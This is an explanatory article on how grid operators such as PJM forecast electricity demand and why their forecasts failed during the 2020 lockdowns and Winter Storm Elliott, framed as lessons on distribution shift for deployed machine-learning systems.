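# Lessons from electricity forecasting failures for detecting distribution shift in deployed AI

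## How is electricity demand forecast, and what counts as a distribution shift?

Electricity load forecasting predicts the load, which is how much power a grid's customers will draw at a given moment. Engineers measure load in megawatts (MW), and a large power plant supplies about 1,000 MW. The forecasts are made by grid operators, which balance supply and demand across a region, such as PJM in the eastern United States or ERCOT in Texas. Neural networks now do much of the forecasting, using past records to learn how load depends on the weather, the calendar and recent demand.

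Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. It can affect any machine-learning system, from a load forecaster to a chatbot, because training data come from the past. Demand forecasters faced large shifts during the 2020 lockdowns and Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, and they left detailed records of what went wrong. Those records are relevant to anyone who deploys a model and has to work out how it can signal that conditions have changed, whether its uncertainty estimates are still reliable after the change, and what to do if they aren't.

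### Why operators schedule plants a day ahead

Batteries and pumped-storage reservoirs cover only a small part of electricity demand, so generators have to produce roughly what customers are drawing at every moment. The frequency of the alternating current falls when they produce too little and rises when they produce too much. According to *System Operations Report*, a monthly PJM presentation (Smith and Kimmel, 2026), a large imbalance can lead to unstable frequency, plants or customers dropping off the grid without warning, and outages that cascade across a region. PJM tracks the mismatch as "area control error", which is zero when generation and load match. North American reliability rules allow that error to stay outside its limits for no more than 30 minutes at a time.

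Matching supply to demand at eight in the morning depends on decisions made the day before or earlier, because many plants take hours to start, crews have to be on site, and gas plants have to secure fuel. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) records that during a cold spell in January 2026, the operator had to commit gas plants by 9 a.m. on a Friday for a period that ran until 10 a.m. the following Tuesday. It relied on forecasts of peak demand up to four days ahead.

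A forecast error therefore leaves the wrong set of plants ready to run. Travis Kavulla, a vice president at the power producer NRG Energy, told S&P Global (2023) that a forecast above the actual load tends to make operators commit plants nobody needs, while a forecast below it leads them to pass over plants with long start-up times. By the time the shortfall is visible, it may be too late to start those plants. Operators would rather pay for idle plants than run short, so they tend to forecast high. ERCOT told S&P Global that its approach is conservative and that its day-ahead forecast usually exceeds the actual load.

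### From weather forecast to committed plants

PJM forecasts monthly peaks for the next 15 years, hourly load for the next seven days, and five-minute load for the next six hours (Anastasio, *Short-Term Load Forecasting*, 2020). Power plant scheduling relies on the hourly forecast. *Benchmarking State Space Models, Transformers, and Recurrent Networks for US Grid Forecasting* (2026) reports that day-ahead commitment uses forecasts 12 to 36 hours ahead, and that deep learning (neural networks with many layers) has largely replaced older statistical methods in short-term load forecasting.

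The process begins with the weather. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) explains that PJM starts receiving hourly weather forecasts six days ahead, from three commercial vendors, for 28 weather stations across its region. PJM averages the three, giving more weight to the vendors that have performed better. In training slides, PJM (2023) estimates that one degree Fahrenheit changes daytime load by about 400 MW where the response is weakest and by about 2,600 MW on the hottest days. A temperature forecast three degrees too low on a hot afternoon can therefore make the demand forecast nearly 8,000 MW too low.

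Besides the weather, PJM uses the calendar (season, day of the week, hour, holidays), recent measured load, and an estimate of what rooftop solar panels will produce. PJM cannot observe those panels directly and sees their output only as lower demand.

PJM feeds these inputs into several models, which it trains on three years of historical data. Some are neural networks. One of these uses unadjusted temperature, another uses an index that accounts for humidity or wind chill, and two have settings for sudden changes in the weather. Other models find past days with similar weather and use the load on those days to guide the forecast. PJM uses several models because they do well in different conditions, such as holidays or extreme temperatures.

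A weighted average then combines the models' predictions into one "ensemble" forecast. If model *k* predicts ŷₖ and has weight wₖ, the ensemble forecast is the sum of wₖŷₖ over all models, with weights that add up to 1. PJM recalculates this forecast every hour as new load measurements and weather forecasts come in. Averaging reduces errors that differ from model to model, because some of them cancel, but it doesn't reduce an error that all the models share. Models trained on the same three years of data may well share an error when the weather falls outside the range of those years.

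Support staff then compare the forecast with current weather and each model's known biases, recommend changes, and settle the final figure with the dispatchers, who run the grid from the control room. Holidays get extra attention because schools and businesses close and habits change. At least two days ahead, the staff check how far the models missed on the same holiday in earlier years and correct for any recurring error. Like the models, this correction relies on past data, so it depends on the coming holiday resembling the earlier ones.

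The last step is commitment, the decision about which plants will run. PJM first runs a day-ahead market that matches generators' offers with electricity suppliers' demand bids, without using PJM's own forecast. After the market clears, PJM compares the result with its forecast and commits more plants until generation can cover the forecast load plus reserve, the capacity an operator keeps available beyond expected load. It can repeat the calculation later if conditions change. By early 2026, the deadline for publishing the day-ahead forecast was 1 p.m., about 18 to 20 hours before the winter morning peak.

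### Residuals, averages and the misses they hide

The residual is the actual load minus the forecast load. A positive residual means that demand was higher than expected, the dangerous direction for a grid. (PJM's own charts use the opposite sign and show over-forecasts as positive.) To summarise many hours, operators typically use the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. With yₜ for the actual load in hour *t*, ŷₜ for the forecast and *n* for the number of hours, the formula is:

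MAPE = (100 / n) × Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ| / yₜ

An invented evening shows both measures at work.

| Hour | Actual load (MW) | Forecast (MW) | Residual (MW) | Error as a share of actual load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 p.m. | 100,000 | 98,000 | +2,000 | 2% |
| 6 p.m. | 110,000 | 111,100 | −1,100 | 1% |
| 7 p.m. | 120,000 | 118,800 | +1,200 | 1% |
| 8 p.m. | 125,000 | 115,000 | +10,000 | 8% |

The MAPE is (2 + 1 + 1 + 8) / 4 = 3%. According to S&P Global, grid operators usually aim for an error of at most 3%, so this forecast meets the target. But at 8 p.m. the grid's planned supply is short by the output of ten large power plants.

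Real months show the same pattern. In January 2026, PJM's average error at peak hours was 1.87%, well within the target, but Smith and Kimmel also report a peak error of 7.65% on 27 January, during the cold spell. If the monthly figure is a plain mean of the daily peak errors, the other 30 days averaged about 1.68%, so the worst day raised the monthly figure by only about 0.2 percentage points. PJM had forecast too much load that day. An equally large under-forecast would have used up some of its reserves, but the monthly average would have been the same.

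Alison Silverstein, a consultant who used to work for the Texas and federal energy regulators, told S&P Global that this kind of evaluation is "wholly inappropriate" because "what matters is not the mean but the misses". She is right about reliability, but the mean is still a fair way to choose between two models for ordinary days, which are most days. PJM partly meets her objection by also listing every day on which the peak error exceeded 3%. RTO Insider's *PJM Operating Committee Briefs* (2025) reported five such days in May 2025.

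### Covariate shift and concept shift

Heidrich, Ludwig and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adaptively coping with concept drifts in energy time series forecasting using profiles* that nearly all load forecasting methods assume future load will resemble past load. This assumption can fail in different ways, which some notation helps to distinguish. Let X be the inputs (temperature, hour, day of the week, recent load) and Y the load. P(X) describes how often each combination of inputs occurs. P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, describes how often each load occurs for given inputs. A forecasting model estimates P(Y|X), or often just its average.

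In a covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. For instance, hot days become more frequent, but people respond to them as they always did. In a concept shift, also called concept drift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same inputs now go with a different load. Covariate shift can cause forecast errors even though the relation between inputs and load still holds, because the model learned that relation only where there were enough training data.

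The simplest problem is an input outside the training range. Suppose the coldest hour in three years of a grid's data was 10°F, with a load of 12,000 MW, and load in those data rises by 100 MW for each degree the temperature falls. When a cold front brings −5°F, the model extends the line by 15 degrees and forecasts 13,500 MW. Below 5°F, however, the region's heat pumps switch to a much less efficient backup heater, and load rises by 250 MW per degree. The actual load is 15,000 MW, so the residual is +1,500 MW, or 10% of the actual load. The customers haven't changed, since they would have behaved the same way three years earlier if it had been as cold.

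Familiar inputs can also arrive in a new combination. In a hypothetical university town, 92°F days occur every summer, while the students are away, and term-time weather has always been mild. On a mild day without students, the load is 3,500 MW. In the model's training data, heat adds 1,400 MW and the students add 300 MW. On a 92°F day in October, with the students in town, the model adds the two effects and predicts 5,200 MW. But the students have air conditioners too, and the load reaches 5,600 MW, a residual of +400 MW or 7%. Every input was within its usual range that day, so checking each one separately would have raised no alarm. This is still formally a covariate shift, because P(X) covers combinations of inputs as well as single values. Winter Storm Elliott was partly a shift of this kind, because it brought extreme cold over a holiday weekend.

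A concept shift can occur without any unusual input. Suppose a steelworks that used 400 MW around the clock closes on a Monday in April. Tuesday is a normal working day at 55°F, for which the model predicts 8,000 MW, as it has for many such days. The actual load is 7,600 MW, a residual of −400 MW, or about 5%. The problem appears in the residuals within hours, but checking the weather and the calendar could not have revealed it. The 2020 lockdowns changed demand in a similar way across whole economies at once.

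Whether a change is a concept shift or a change in P(X) depends on the model's inputs. A chart in PJM's slides shows midday April load in its Mid-Atlantic region falling from 2016 to 2023 as rooftop solar spread. For a model without solar input, this is a concept shift, because the same sunny noon goes with less and less load. If the model receives an estimate of solar output, the growth in panels becomes a change in P(X), which the model has at least some means of handling. Sometimes the missing input arrives too late to use. Schools in PJM's region announce snow closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., long after the 1 p.m. forecast deadline, and PJM lists closures among the reasons it overestimated load in January 2026.

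Shifts also differ in timing. Heidrich and colleagues distinguish sudden drift, gradual drift (the old and new patterns alternate until the new one prevails), incremental drift (a series of small changes) and recurring drift (an old pattern returns). To test forecasting methods, they added artificial drifts to the recorded load of three consumers on a university campus. The load rose by 2 or 4 kilowatts from one hour to the next in a sudden drift, and by the same amount over 999 hourly steps, or about six weeks, in an incremental one. A sudden shift that lasts is a regime change, and it gives a forecaster the least time to adapt.

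A large forecast error can occur without a distribution shift. PJM's peak forecast was off by more than 3% on eleven days in January and July 2026. Smith and Kimmel, covering January, and Smoker and Kimmel (2026), covering July in *System Operations Report*, attribute ten of these errors to the weather, mostly to temperatures that differed from the forecast. The exception was 20 January, when demand after a holiday was lower than expected despite colder temperatures. When the temperature forecast is wrong, the model receives a false X, but its estimate of P(Y|X) may still be sound. To separate these causes, PJM runs a daily "backcast", in which the models forecast the same hours again using the weather that actually occurred. Errors that disappear in the backcast came from the weather forecast, while those that remain point to the model or to a change in demand.

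### Why load forecasting makes a good test case

A backcast is possible only because actual demand is known so quickly. A forecast for 8 a.m. tomorrow can be checked against demand measured at that time, and the next hour's forecast can be checked an hour later. A bank that predicts whether borrowers will repay may wait years to learn how accurate its model was.

PJM also makes its errors public. It posts its forecasts online twice an hour, according to its *Daily Load Forecasts Show Larger Grid Picture*, and presents its average errors every month. For July 2026, the average error was 1.60% over all hours and 1.77% at the peak. Smoker and Kimmel gave a reason for each of the seven days with errors above 3%.

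Outside investigators also examine large failures. After Winter Storm Elliott, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity markets, opened a joint inquiry with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the reliability standards. Although the over-forecast of January 2026 did not threaten anyone's supply, PJM reviewed it within days, and PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), analyzed it in April.

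## What happened to demand forecasts when the 2020 lockdowns began?

When governments closed schools and workplaces in March 2020, the inputs to load forecasting models still looked normal. Temperatures were within their usual range and the calendar showed working days, but people no longer used electricity as they usually did on such days. The distribution of inputs, P(X), barely changed, but the distribution of demand given those inputs, P(Y|X), did, so the lockdowns were a concept shift. Israel is an unusually clear example because the average temperature was 21°C on 8, 16 and 29 March. No emergency measures applied on 8 March, partial restrictions were in force on 16 March, and by 29 March the country had been under a state of emergency for ten days. Consumption was substantially lower on each date than on the one before.

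### Less load, and a later morning

*Impact of the COVID-19 Lockdown on the Electricity System of Great Britain* (2021) compares the week of 2 March with the week of 23 March, when the British lockdown began. Average demand was 24% lower in the later week, and peak demand was 20% lower. Warmer weather would explain a drop of only about 2%. Demand fell by 20–40% in New York City, Italy, Spain, India and China's Hubei province, according to EPRI Journal's *Despite Big Demand Swings, Grid Operators Have Kept the Power on*.

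The daily pattern of demand changed too. T&D World's *PJM Interconnection Likens COVID-19 Demand Impact to a Snow Day* (2020) reports that from 17 to 19 March, PJM's morning peak came at 9 or 10 a.m. instead of 8, and both daily peaks were about 5% lower than expected. For *Power forecasters struggle to find grid's 'new normal'* (2020), Tomich interviewed forecasters at PJM and at MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. The article reports that by mid-April, weekday peaks had moved from 8 a.m. towards lunchtime, and the usual evening peak had disappeared. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) found that weekday demand in France came to resemble Saturday demand.

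Homes used more electricity while offices and factories used less, but grid operators could see only the total. As Chris Pilong, PJM's director of operations planning, told Tomich, "all we see is the net difference". That made it hard to tell which part of a model had gone wrong. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) suggests that in a lockdown, forecasters can expect the effect of temperature to hold steady while the weekly pattern changes. However, *ESO Forward Plan 2020-21 Monthly Reporting* (2020), from National Grid ESO, which then operated Great Britain's grid, noted in May that people at home responded more strongly and less predictably to the weather. If so, subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast would not have been enough.

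### PJM's errors, and everyone else's

To separate the effect of the lockdown from that of the weather, one analysis of PJM's hourly load paired each hour of 2020 with the hour from 2014–2019 that had the most similar weather, on the same weekday and at the same time of day. Relative to the same comparison for January and February, consumption from 1 March to 7 April was 10.6% lower. The pairs were not matched by month, so longer spring evenings may account for part of that difference.

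PJM's day-ahead demand forecast, as of 9:45 a.m. the day before, was off by about 3% on average during this period. March 2020 was its fourth-worst month for accuracy since January 2014. Accuracy did not improve in the first week of April, and at that rate April would have been the worst month since January 2014.

Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations*, tracked all seven U.S. regional grid operators into July 2020. The table gives their day-ahead MAPE for 2020, with 2019 in parentheses. The July figures cover only the first half of the month.

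| Month | California | MISO | New England | New York | PJM | Great Plains (SPP) | Texas (ERCOT) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 3.4 (2.7) | 2.9 (1.6) | 2.5 (2.3) | 2.3 (2.8) | 2.9 (1.9) | 4.9 (4.0) | 1.8 (2.7) | 3.0 (2.6) |
| April | 3.9 (2.8) | 3.0 (1.3) | 2.7 (2.5) | 2.7 (3.1) | 2.8 (2.3) | 4.5 (3.8) | 2.3 (2.2) | 3.1 (2.6) |
| May | 6.0 (2.7) | 1.7 (1.3) | 3.1 (2.4) | 2.0 (3.2) | 2.4 (1.7) | 3.9 (3.1) | 2.9 (2.3) | 3.1 (2.4) |
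| June | 4.3 (4.1) | 2.4 (1.8) | 2.5 (2.4) | 2.4 (3.1) | 2.7 (2.0) | 3.1 (3.0) | 2.5 (3.0) | 2.8 (2.8) |
| July | 3.9 (3.1) | 1.7 (1.6) | 2.1 (3.1) | 2.0 (2.8) | 1.8 (2.4) | 4.2 (3.0) | 1.4 (2.1) | 2.4 (2.6) |

PJM's forecasts were slightly more accurate in April than in March. MISO's April error was more than double that of a year earlier, and California's error was highest in May, when most other operators' forecasts were already improving. Ruan and colleagues conclude that the overall effect was limited and that errors stayed within a tolerable range. The effect was modest in monthly averages, with the mean error peaking at 3.1% in April and May, compared with 2.6% and 2.4% in the same months of 2019.

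New York's errors in the table were lower than in 2019 in every month, but two studies found that they rose after the lockdown began. *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) compares the four weeks after the stay-at-home orders with the same weeks of 2019 and finds larger errors in both New York and Florida. New York's errors later shrank again, but Florida's did not. Benatia, in *Electricity Markets Under Lockdown*, also found a temporary rise in New York. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, because the state's order took effect on 22 March and the March average therefore includes three fairly normal weeks, but it doesn't explain April. The comparisons also depend on how errors are measured and which period counts as normal.

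### How a 10% fall in load became a 3% error

A model that takes recent load as an input will partly adjust to a lasting fall in load, even without retraining. Suppose a lockdown cuts a grid's normal load from 100,000 MW to 90,000 MW, and a model gives a weight of 0.3 to the load expected from the weather and the calendar and 0.7 to the latest measured load. Its first forecast is still 100,000 MW, which is 11% too high. Once the measurements reflect the lockdown, the forecast becomes 0.3 × 100,000 + 0.7 × 90,000 = 93,000 MW, and the error drops to 3.3%. The error then stays there because the model still gives some weight to the load expected on a normal day.

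PJM's models use recent load. Rob Allerman of Enverus, which sells load forecasts, told Tomich about a similar process. If load at 8 a.m. falls from 50,000 to 45,000 MW, the company's model lowers its forecast after one day and lowers it again if the next day looks the same.

PJM also adjusted its forecasts as restrictions spread. *Operating the Power Grid During a Pandemic* (Chen, Bryson and colleagues, 2022) reports that PJM would normally have expected a load of about 100,000 MW on Monday 16 March. It lowered the forecast to about 94,500 MW, and the actual load was about 95,500 MW. The adjustment replaced an overestimate of 4,500 MW (4.7%) with an underestimate of 1,000 MW (1%). The error was smaller, but underestimating load is riskier for a grid than overestimating it.

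PJM's errors were much smaller than the fall in load, probably because its forecasts used recent load data and staff adjusted them. The averages also include early March, before most closures. The published errors don't separate these factors, so we can only infer how much each contributed.

French forecasts suggest that using recent load as an input only partly protects a model against a sudden change in demand. The electricity company EDF relies mainly on generalized additive models, which add up separate curves for the effects of temperature, time of year and other inputs. Obst and colleagues report that forecasts from such models are usually off by about 1%, but were off by about 5% in the first weeks of lockdown, so experts had to correct them. The version they describe, before they made it adaptive, already uses the load from the previous day and the previous week, but for the first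 seven days of a lockdown, the load from a week earlier predates the lockdown.

### Britain and Italy

Great Britain's operator, National Grid ESO, met its forecasting targets in the first months. It reported an average day-ahead error of 598 MW in April 2020, against a benchmark of 654 MW, and 535 MW in May, against 546 MW. It said its preparations had helped it avoid some of the large errors seen elsewhere in Europe.

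The change in demand may itself have made forecasting easier. *Impact of the COVID-19 Lockdown on the Electricity System of Great Britain* finds that the percentage error of one day-ahead forecast fell in the first lockdown week, and suggests that demand is easier to predict when it varies less during the day. Ben Young of the British control centre said in an interview for npower Business Solutions' *Managing energy demand over lockdown* that the usual morning rise had almost disappeared. However, one week is limited evidence, and forecasts made about an hour ahead didn't clearly improve. The official benchmark is also in megawatts, and with load so far below normal, an error could shrink in megawatts and still grow as a share of load.

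For forecasts more than a week ahead, Young's colleagues mostly extended the latest week into the future, assuming restrictions would stay the same. They also began to find it useful to give a highest and lowest value alongside the central forecast.

Chen and colleagues put the Italian national operator's average forecast error in March and April at 1.99%, only slightly above the 1.74% of 2019. *Analyzing the Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Energy Demand* (2021) finds that the same operator's average error in northern Italy was about four times its normal size. These findings can both be true because the two sources measure error differently, and because over-forecasts in one region can offset under-forecasts in another in the national total. A low national error therefore doesn't rule out large errors in the regions that grid operators have to manage.

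### Which models failed most

The forecast errors that operators published reflect the work of both models and people. To measure how the models perform without human input, researchers trained them on pre-pandemic data and tested them on data from 2020.

*In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (Pelekis, Schoinas and colleagues, 2023) compared three kinds of neural network for forecasting Portugal's national load, measured every 15 minutes. N-BEATS passes recent load through a deep stack of simple layers, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the series step by step and carries information forward, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN) applies small filters across a stretch of past load. The models were trained on data from 2009–2017 and tested on 2019. The best N-BEATS model had an average error of 2.00%, compared with 2.09% for the best LSTM and 2.24%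 for the best TCN. A simpler method that looks for similar past sequences of days had an error of 3.33%.

The team then retrained the best model of each kind with one more year of data and tested it on 2020. Errors rose markedly in spring and summer. N-BEATS and the LSTM lost the most accuracy during the lockdown, while the TCN, the least accurate of the three in 2019, lost much less. Pelekis and colleagues suggest that this was because the TCN had "underfitted", meaning that it had learned the old patterns less closely.

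That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. It tested one model of each kind on one country and one crisis, and none of the networks received weather data. The LSTM and the TCN received calendar information, but N-BEATS forecast from the last ten days of load alone. N-BEATS still did badly, even though its inputs would have contained only lockdown days after a week and a half. The rules it used to turn those inputs into a forecast still came from normal years.

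Wang and Wang (2021), in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, trained networks on New York load and weather data from before the stay-at-home order, then forecast load for the ten weeks after it. They used an LSTM, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is a simpler relative of the LSTM, and a fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. They also trained each network on weekends alone, reasoning that life under lockdown resembled a weekend.

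| Network | Error before the order | Error after the order | Error after the order, trained on weekends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2.97% | 4.48% | 4.04% |
| LSTM | 3.22% | 5.32% | 3.85% |
| GRU | 2.78% | 4.85% | 4.13% |

These results only weakly support the underfitting explanation. The GRU was the most accurate network before the order, and its error grew the most, by 74%. But the LSTM was the least accurate, and its error grew by 65%, more than the fully connected network's 51%. Wang and Wang dropped ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates from past values and past errors, because it was so inaccurate.

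Training only on weekends cut the error by 0.9 percentage points on average, about the same as the gap between the best and worst networks. This helped even though it discarded most of the data, because the weekday data came from a routine that had stopped. Adding information about the pandemic didn't always help. When Wang and Wang retrained the networks each week with daily counts of cases and deaths, errors rose to between 5.4% and 8.1%. Those counts had been zero for almost all of the training period, so the networks had little data for learning how they affected load.

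In the original test, daily errors exceeded 10% at times between about the 40th and the 60th day after the order, so large errors weren't limited to the initial shock. Knowing when the lockdowns took place wasn't enough to fix the forecasts. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) added a yes-or-no input for lockdown weeks to a forecasting model, using dates collected afterwards. The model estimated that lockdowns cut load by 5,600 MW in France and 3,300 MW in Germany, but it still had difficulty capturing the change, since a single yes-or-no input can't represent a fall in load that deepens and then fades.

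Every kind of forecasting model was vulnerable, and the evidence is too limited to rank them. The clearest pattern is that models of any design did badly when what they had learned depended on the pre-lockdown working week.

### How the forecasters found out

A standard day-ahead forecast gives a single load figure for each hour, with no indication of whether the day resembles those in the training data. Operators' accounts mention no warnings from the models. Staff learned of the change from the news and from the errors in their own forecasts.

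Forecasters knew from the news that a disruption was coming, but not when it would affect load. In northern Italy, the restrictions of 23 February had no visible effect on total demand, while those of 9 March had a strong one. In France, Obst and colleagues count 16 March as the first day of lockdown, a day before the official start, because behavior had already changed. MISO faced a mix of state and city orders. Its forecasting manager, Blagoy Borissov, told Tomich that it was difficult to work out when load would change, by how much, and why.

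The residuals showed how far demand had shifted, and they had a consistent sign. J.T. Smith, MISO's director of operations planning, said that the operator had been over-forecasting as demand fell. Random errors fall on both sides of zero, so a run of misses in the same direction suggests a persistent error in the model. PJM used backcasts, which remove errors in the weather forecast, and treated the remaining gap between predicted and actual demand as the effect of the pandemic. It then used that gap to refine later forecasts.

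New York's operator built a separate "COVID model" alongside its production model. Slides by Alonge and Edelson (2020), in *Forecasting and Operation Challenges Under Coronavirus Conditions*, compare the two models' errors in June. The operator also tracked how load in each region was changing and whether it was responding differently to the weather.

Forecasters had no good precedent for the lockdowns, so they tried treating weekdays as weekends, holidays or snow days. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) reports that treating every day as a weekend was far from sufficient, and that even after a month of manual adjustments, errors in Germany and California were much larger in April 2020 than a year earlier.

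In one rare case, forecasters in India knew exactly when demand would change. On 3 April, Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked the country to switch off its lights for nine minutes at 9 p.m. on Sunday 5 April. Grid operators prepared by turning down coal plants and increasing hydropower, which they could adjust quickly. Load fell by 32,000 MW and recovered without a major outage. Operators could plan for the drop because they knew about Modi's request, which a model trained on past Sundays could not have predicted.

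### Why the errors did little damage

The lockdowns began in a mild season in much of the northern hemisphere, when neither heating nor air conditioning pushes load to its peak, so grids had spare capacity. March 2020 was PJM's fourth-worst month since 2014 by percentage error, but only the 23rd-worst of 76 by total megawatt-hours missed. Most of the errors were also over-forecasts, which are safer than under-forecasts. MISO paid for plants it didn't need as a result, but MISO and PJM reported no effect on reliability.

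Some grids became much more expensive to run. National Grid ESO spent £122 million on balancing supply and demand in April, against a benchmark of £67 million. In Italy, *(Machine) Learning from the COVID-19 Lockdown about Electricity Market Performance* (2022) estimates that changing power plants' schedules after the market closed cost 37% more than it otherwise would have, or €129 million over seven weeks. Forecast errors probably explain little of the British increase, since Britain's forecasts met their target that month. The operator blamed the low demand itself, which made the grid harder to keep stable.

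The recovery was the greater danger. Smith worried that a model that had adjusted to low demand would forecast too little once businesses reopened, possibly just as summer heat arrived. In the United States, this under-forecasting didn't show up in the monthly averages, and by early July the mean error was slightly below its 2019 level. Britain's forecasts did worse later. According to Current±'s *National Grid ESO fails to hit benchmarks*, the average day-ahead error in August was 510 MW, against a benchmark of 447 MW, as the pandemic disrupted holiday plans in what had been one of the easiest months to forecast.

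## Why did forecasts miss demand in Winter Storm Elliott, and have later storms gone better?

Forecasts for Winter Storm Elliott were too low, and power plants were failing at the same time, whereas most errors during the lockdowns were over-forecasts, when operators had power to spare. The storm reached the central United States by 21 December 2022 and covered most of the east on 23 and 24 December. *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), from a joint investigation by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, records that the temperature in Chattanooga, Tennessee, fell from 49°F to 7°F. According to S&P Global, temperatures in parts of PJM's region fell 29 degrees in 12 hours on 23 December. PJM's previous record was a drop of 22 degrees, in 2014.

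### Two peaks, each missed by about 9,000 MW

PJM gives these figures for the two worst days:

| Day | Forecast peak (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Residual (MW) | Error as a share of actual load | Error as a share of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 23 December | 126,968 | 136,010 | +9,042 | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| Saturday 24 December | 121,723 | 131,113 | +9,390 | 7.2% | 7.7% |

MAPE divides by the actual load, so 6.6% and 7.2% are the figures to compare with PJM's 3% target. According to FERC, PJM's peak error exceeded that target on only one day between 1 and 23 December, so its recent accuracy gave no warning of these errors.

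Early press reports gave larger forecast errors. Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm* put demand 10% above the forecast. In April 2023, S&P Global reported a peak of roughly 140,500 MW and called it 8% above the forecast of 127,000 MW, although the difference is almost 11%. PJM released its full analysis on 17 July 2023 (PJM, *Winter Storm Elliott Info*), and the figures in that analysis are the better ones to use.

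Even the final figures depend on what counts as load. During the storm, PJM called on customers who had agreed to use less electricity in an emergency ("demand response"). The peak of 136,010 MW includes the load those customers gave up. Without it, the peak on 23 December was 135,296 MW and the error 6.2%. Including it gives a fairer test, because the forecast was meant to predict what customers would use without being asked to cut back. PJM's analysis also mentions an evening peak of about 136,000 MW on 24 December, which is hard to reconcile with 131,113 MW and may be the previous evening's figure.

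The timing of demand was as unusual as its size. On a typical winter day, load peaks in the morning, dips around midday and peaks again in the evening. On 23 December, load climbed almost all day as the cold front crossed the region, from 88,237 MW in the hour ending at 5 a.m. to 133,096 MW in the hour ending at 10 p.m. It barely fell overnight. In the first hour of 24 December it was 124,757 MW, about 3,000 MW above PJM's forecast peak for that day. The overnight low was higher than the peak on any 24 December in the previous ten years.

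### How staff adjusted the forecasts

PJM's staff moved the two forecasts in opposite directions.

On Thursday 22 December, forecasters and dispatchers raised their forecast of the next day's peak from 124,600 MW to about 127,000 MW. This reduced Friday's error, which would otherwise have been 11,410 MW, or 8.4% of actual load.

By contrast, PJM's team lowered its forecast for Saturday. On Thursday it had drafted a preliminary peak of 124,000 MW. While the team was working on the final version on Friday, load was running below that day's forecast. The team concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would continue to do so on Saturday. The final forecast was 121,723 MW, which was 9,390 MW too low. The draft would have been 7,113 MW (5.4%) too low, so the 2,277 MW revision accounts for about a quarter of Saturday's error. The holiday explanation was probably the main reason for the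 revision, although PJM doesn't break the revision down by cause, and a new weather forecast may have contributed.

The holiday explanation was easy to believe because PJM's forecasts for the Christmas period had more often been too high than too low. In recent years the forecast team had improved its procedures to correct for this. Such a correction lowers the forecast, which is appropriate for an ordinary holiday but dangerous when severe cold is about to push demand up.

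Friday morning's residuals were real, but they came from different weather, because the front hadn't yet crossed the whole region. Gas pipeline operators reported that morning that demand had not picked up much, particularly in the east. Such residuals can mislead a forecaster. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model overestimates holiday load by 2,000 MW and underestimates the effect of extreme cold by 11,000 MW. On a mild holiday morning only the holiday error appears, so the residual is −2,000 MW, and the forecaster reasonably takes 2,000 MW off the next day's forecast. The next day is both extremely cold and a holiday, so the correction makes the forecast 11,000 MW too low instead of 9,000 MW.

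During the lockdowns, a run of forecast errors with the same sign was good evidence about the next day, because conditions changed little from day to day. On 23 December, conditions were changing by the hour. A backcast using that morning's measured temperatures might have helped distinguish a holiday effect from a front arriving late, but it could not have shown how customers would respond to cold that most of them hadn't felt yet. By the hour ending at 6 p.m., load had reached 130,856 MW, above the day's forecast peak.

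### Had the models really never seen such conditions?

PJM told S&P Global that "the model had never seen the conditions that occurred on Dec. 23". This is literally correct, because PJM had trained its models on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, and the cold was outside the range of those years. It also came with a rapid fall in temperature, strong winds, ice and snow, all unusually early in the winter. The training data also had no Christmas Eve that fell on a Saturday, which had last happened in 2016.

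Other operators had the same problem. FERC found that most of those it examined trained their models on only three years of data. For one of them, the cold was three standard deviations below its normal December lows, which would be about a one-in-700 event if those lows followed a bell curve.

A model can't safely extend a winter pattern to such temperatures, because heat pumps start to rely on their backup heaters. FERC reports that a home with a heat pump can use four times as much electricity per hour at −10°F as at 32°F. A rapid drop in temperature also raises demand. Heaters normally switch on and off, so only some draw power at any moment, but when the temperature plunges and people leave their thermostats alone, the heaters run continuously and far more are on at once. Two large southern utilities, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and Southern Company, told investigators that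 winter demand has no saturation point like the one air conditioning reaches in summer.

On this account, Elliott was a covariate shift, because the weather was new but customers' response to such weather had not changed. PJM staff checked federal heating statistics and found no switch to electric heating large enough to explain the under-forecast, which supports this reading. The evidence is less clear for other regions. FERC lists changes in consumer behavior, population growth and new kinds of load among the possible causes, and those would be concept shifts.

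Wrong temperature forecasts explain only part of the error. Operators that ran backcasts, redoing their load forecasts with the actual temperatures, found that the forecasts were still off. The remaining error could have come from the unfamiliar cold, the holiday or changes in the customers themselves, and a backcast alone can't separate these causes.

The explanation looks weaker as an excuse, because grid operators knew that severe cold was coming. On 14 December the National Weather Service warned of a high risk of "much below normal temperatures" across most of the country east of the Rockies for 22 to 25 December. TVA recognized the threat the same day, and MISO and SPP, the operator for the Great Plains, followed a day later. PJM's forecasters alerted its dispatchers on 19 December. Sotkiewicz (2023) stressed in a set of workshop slides, *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance*, that the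 winter weather was well known in advance.

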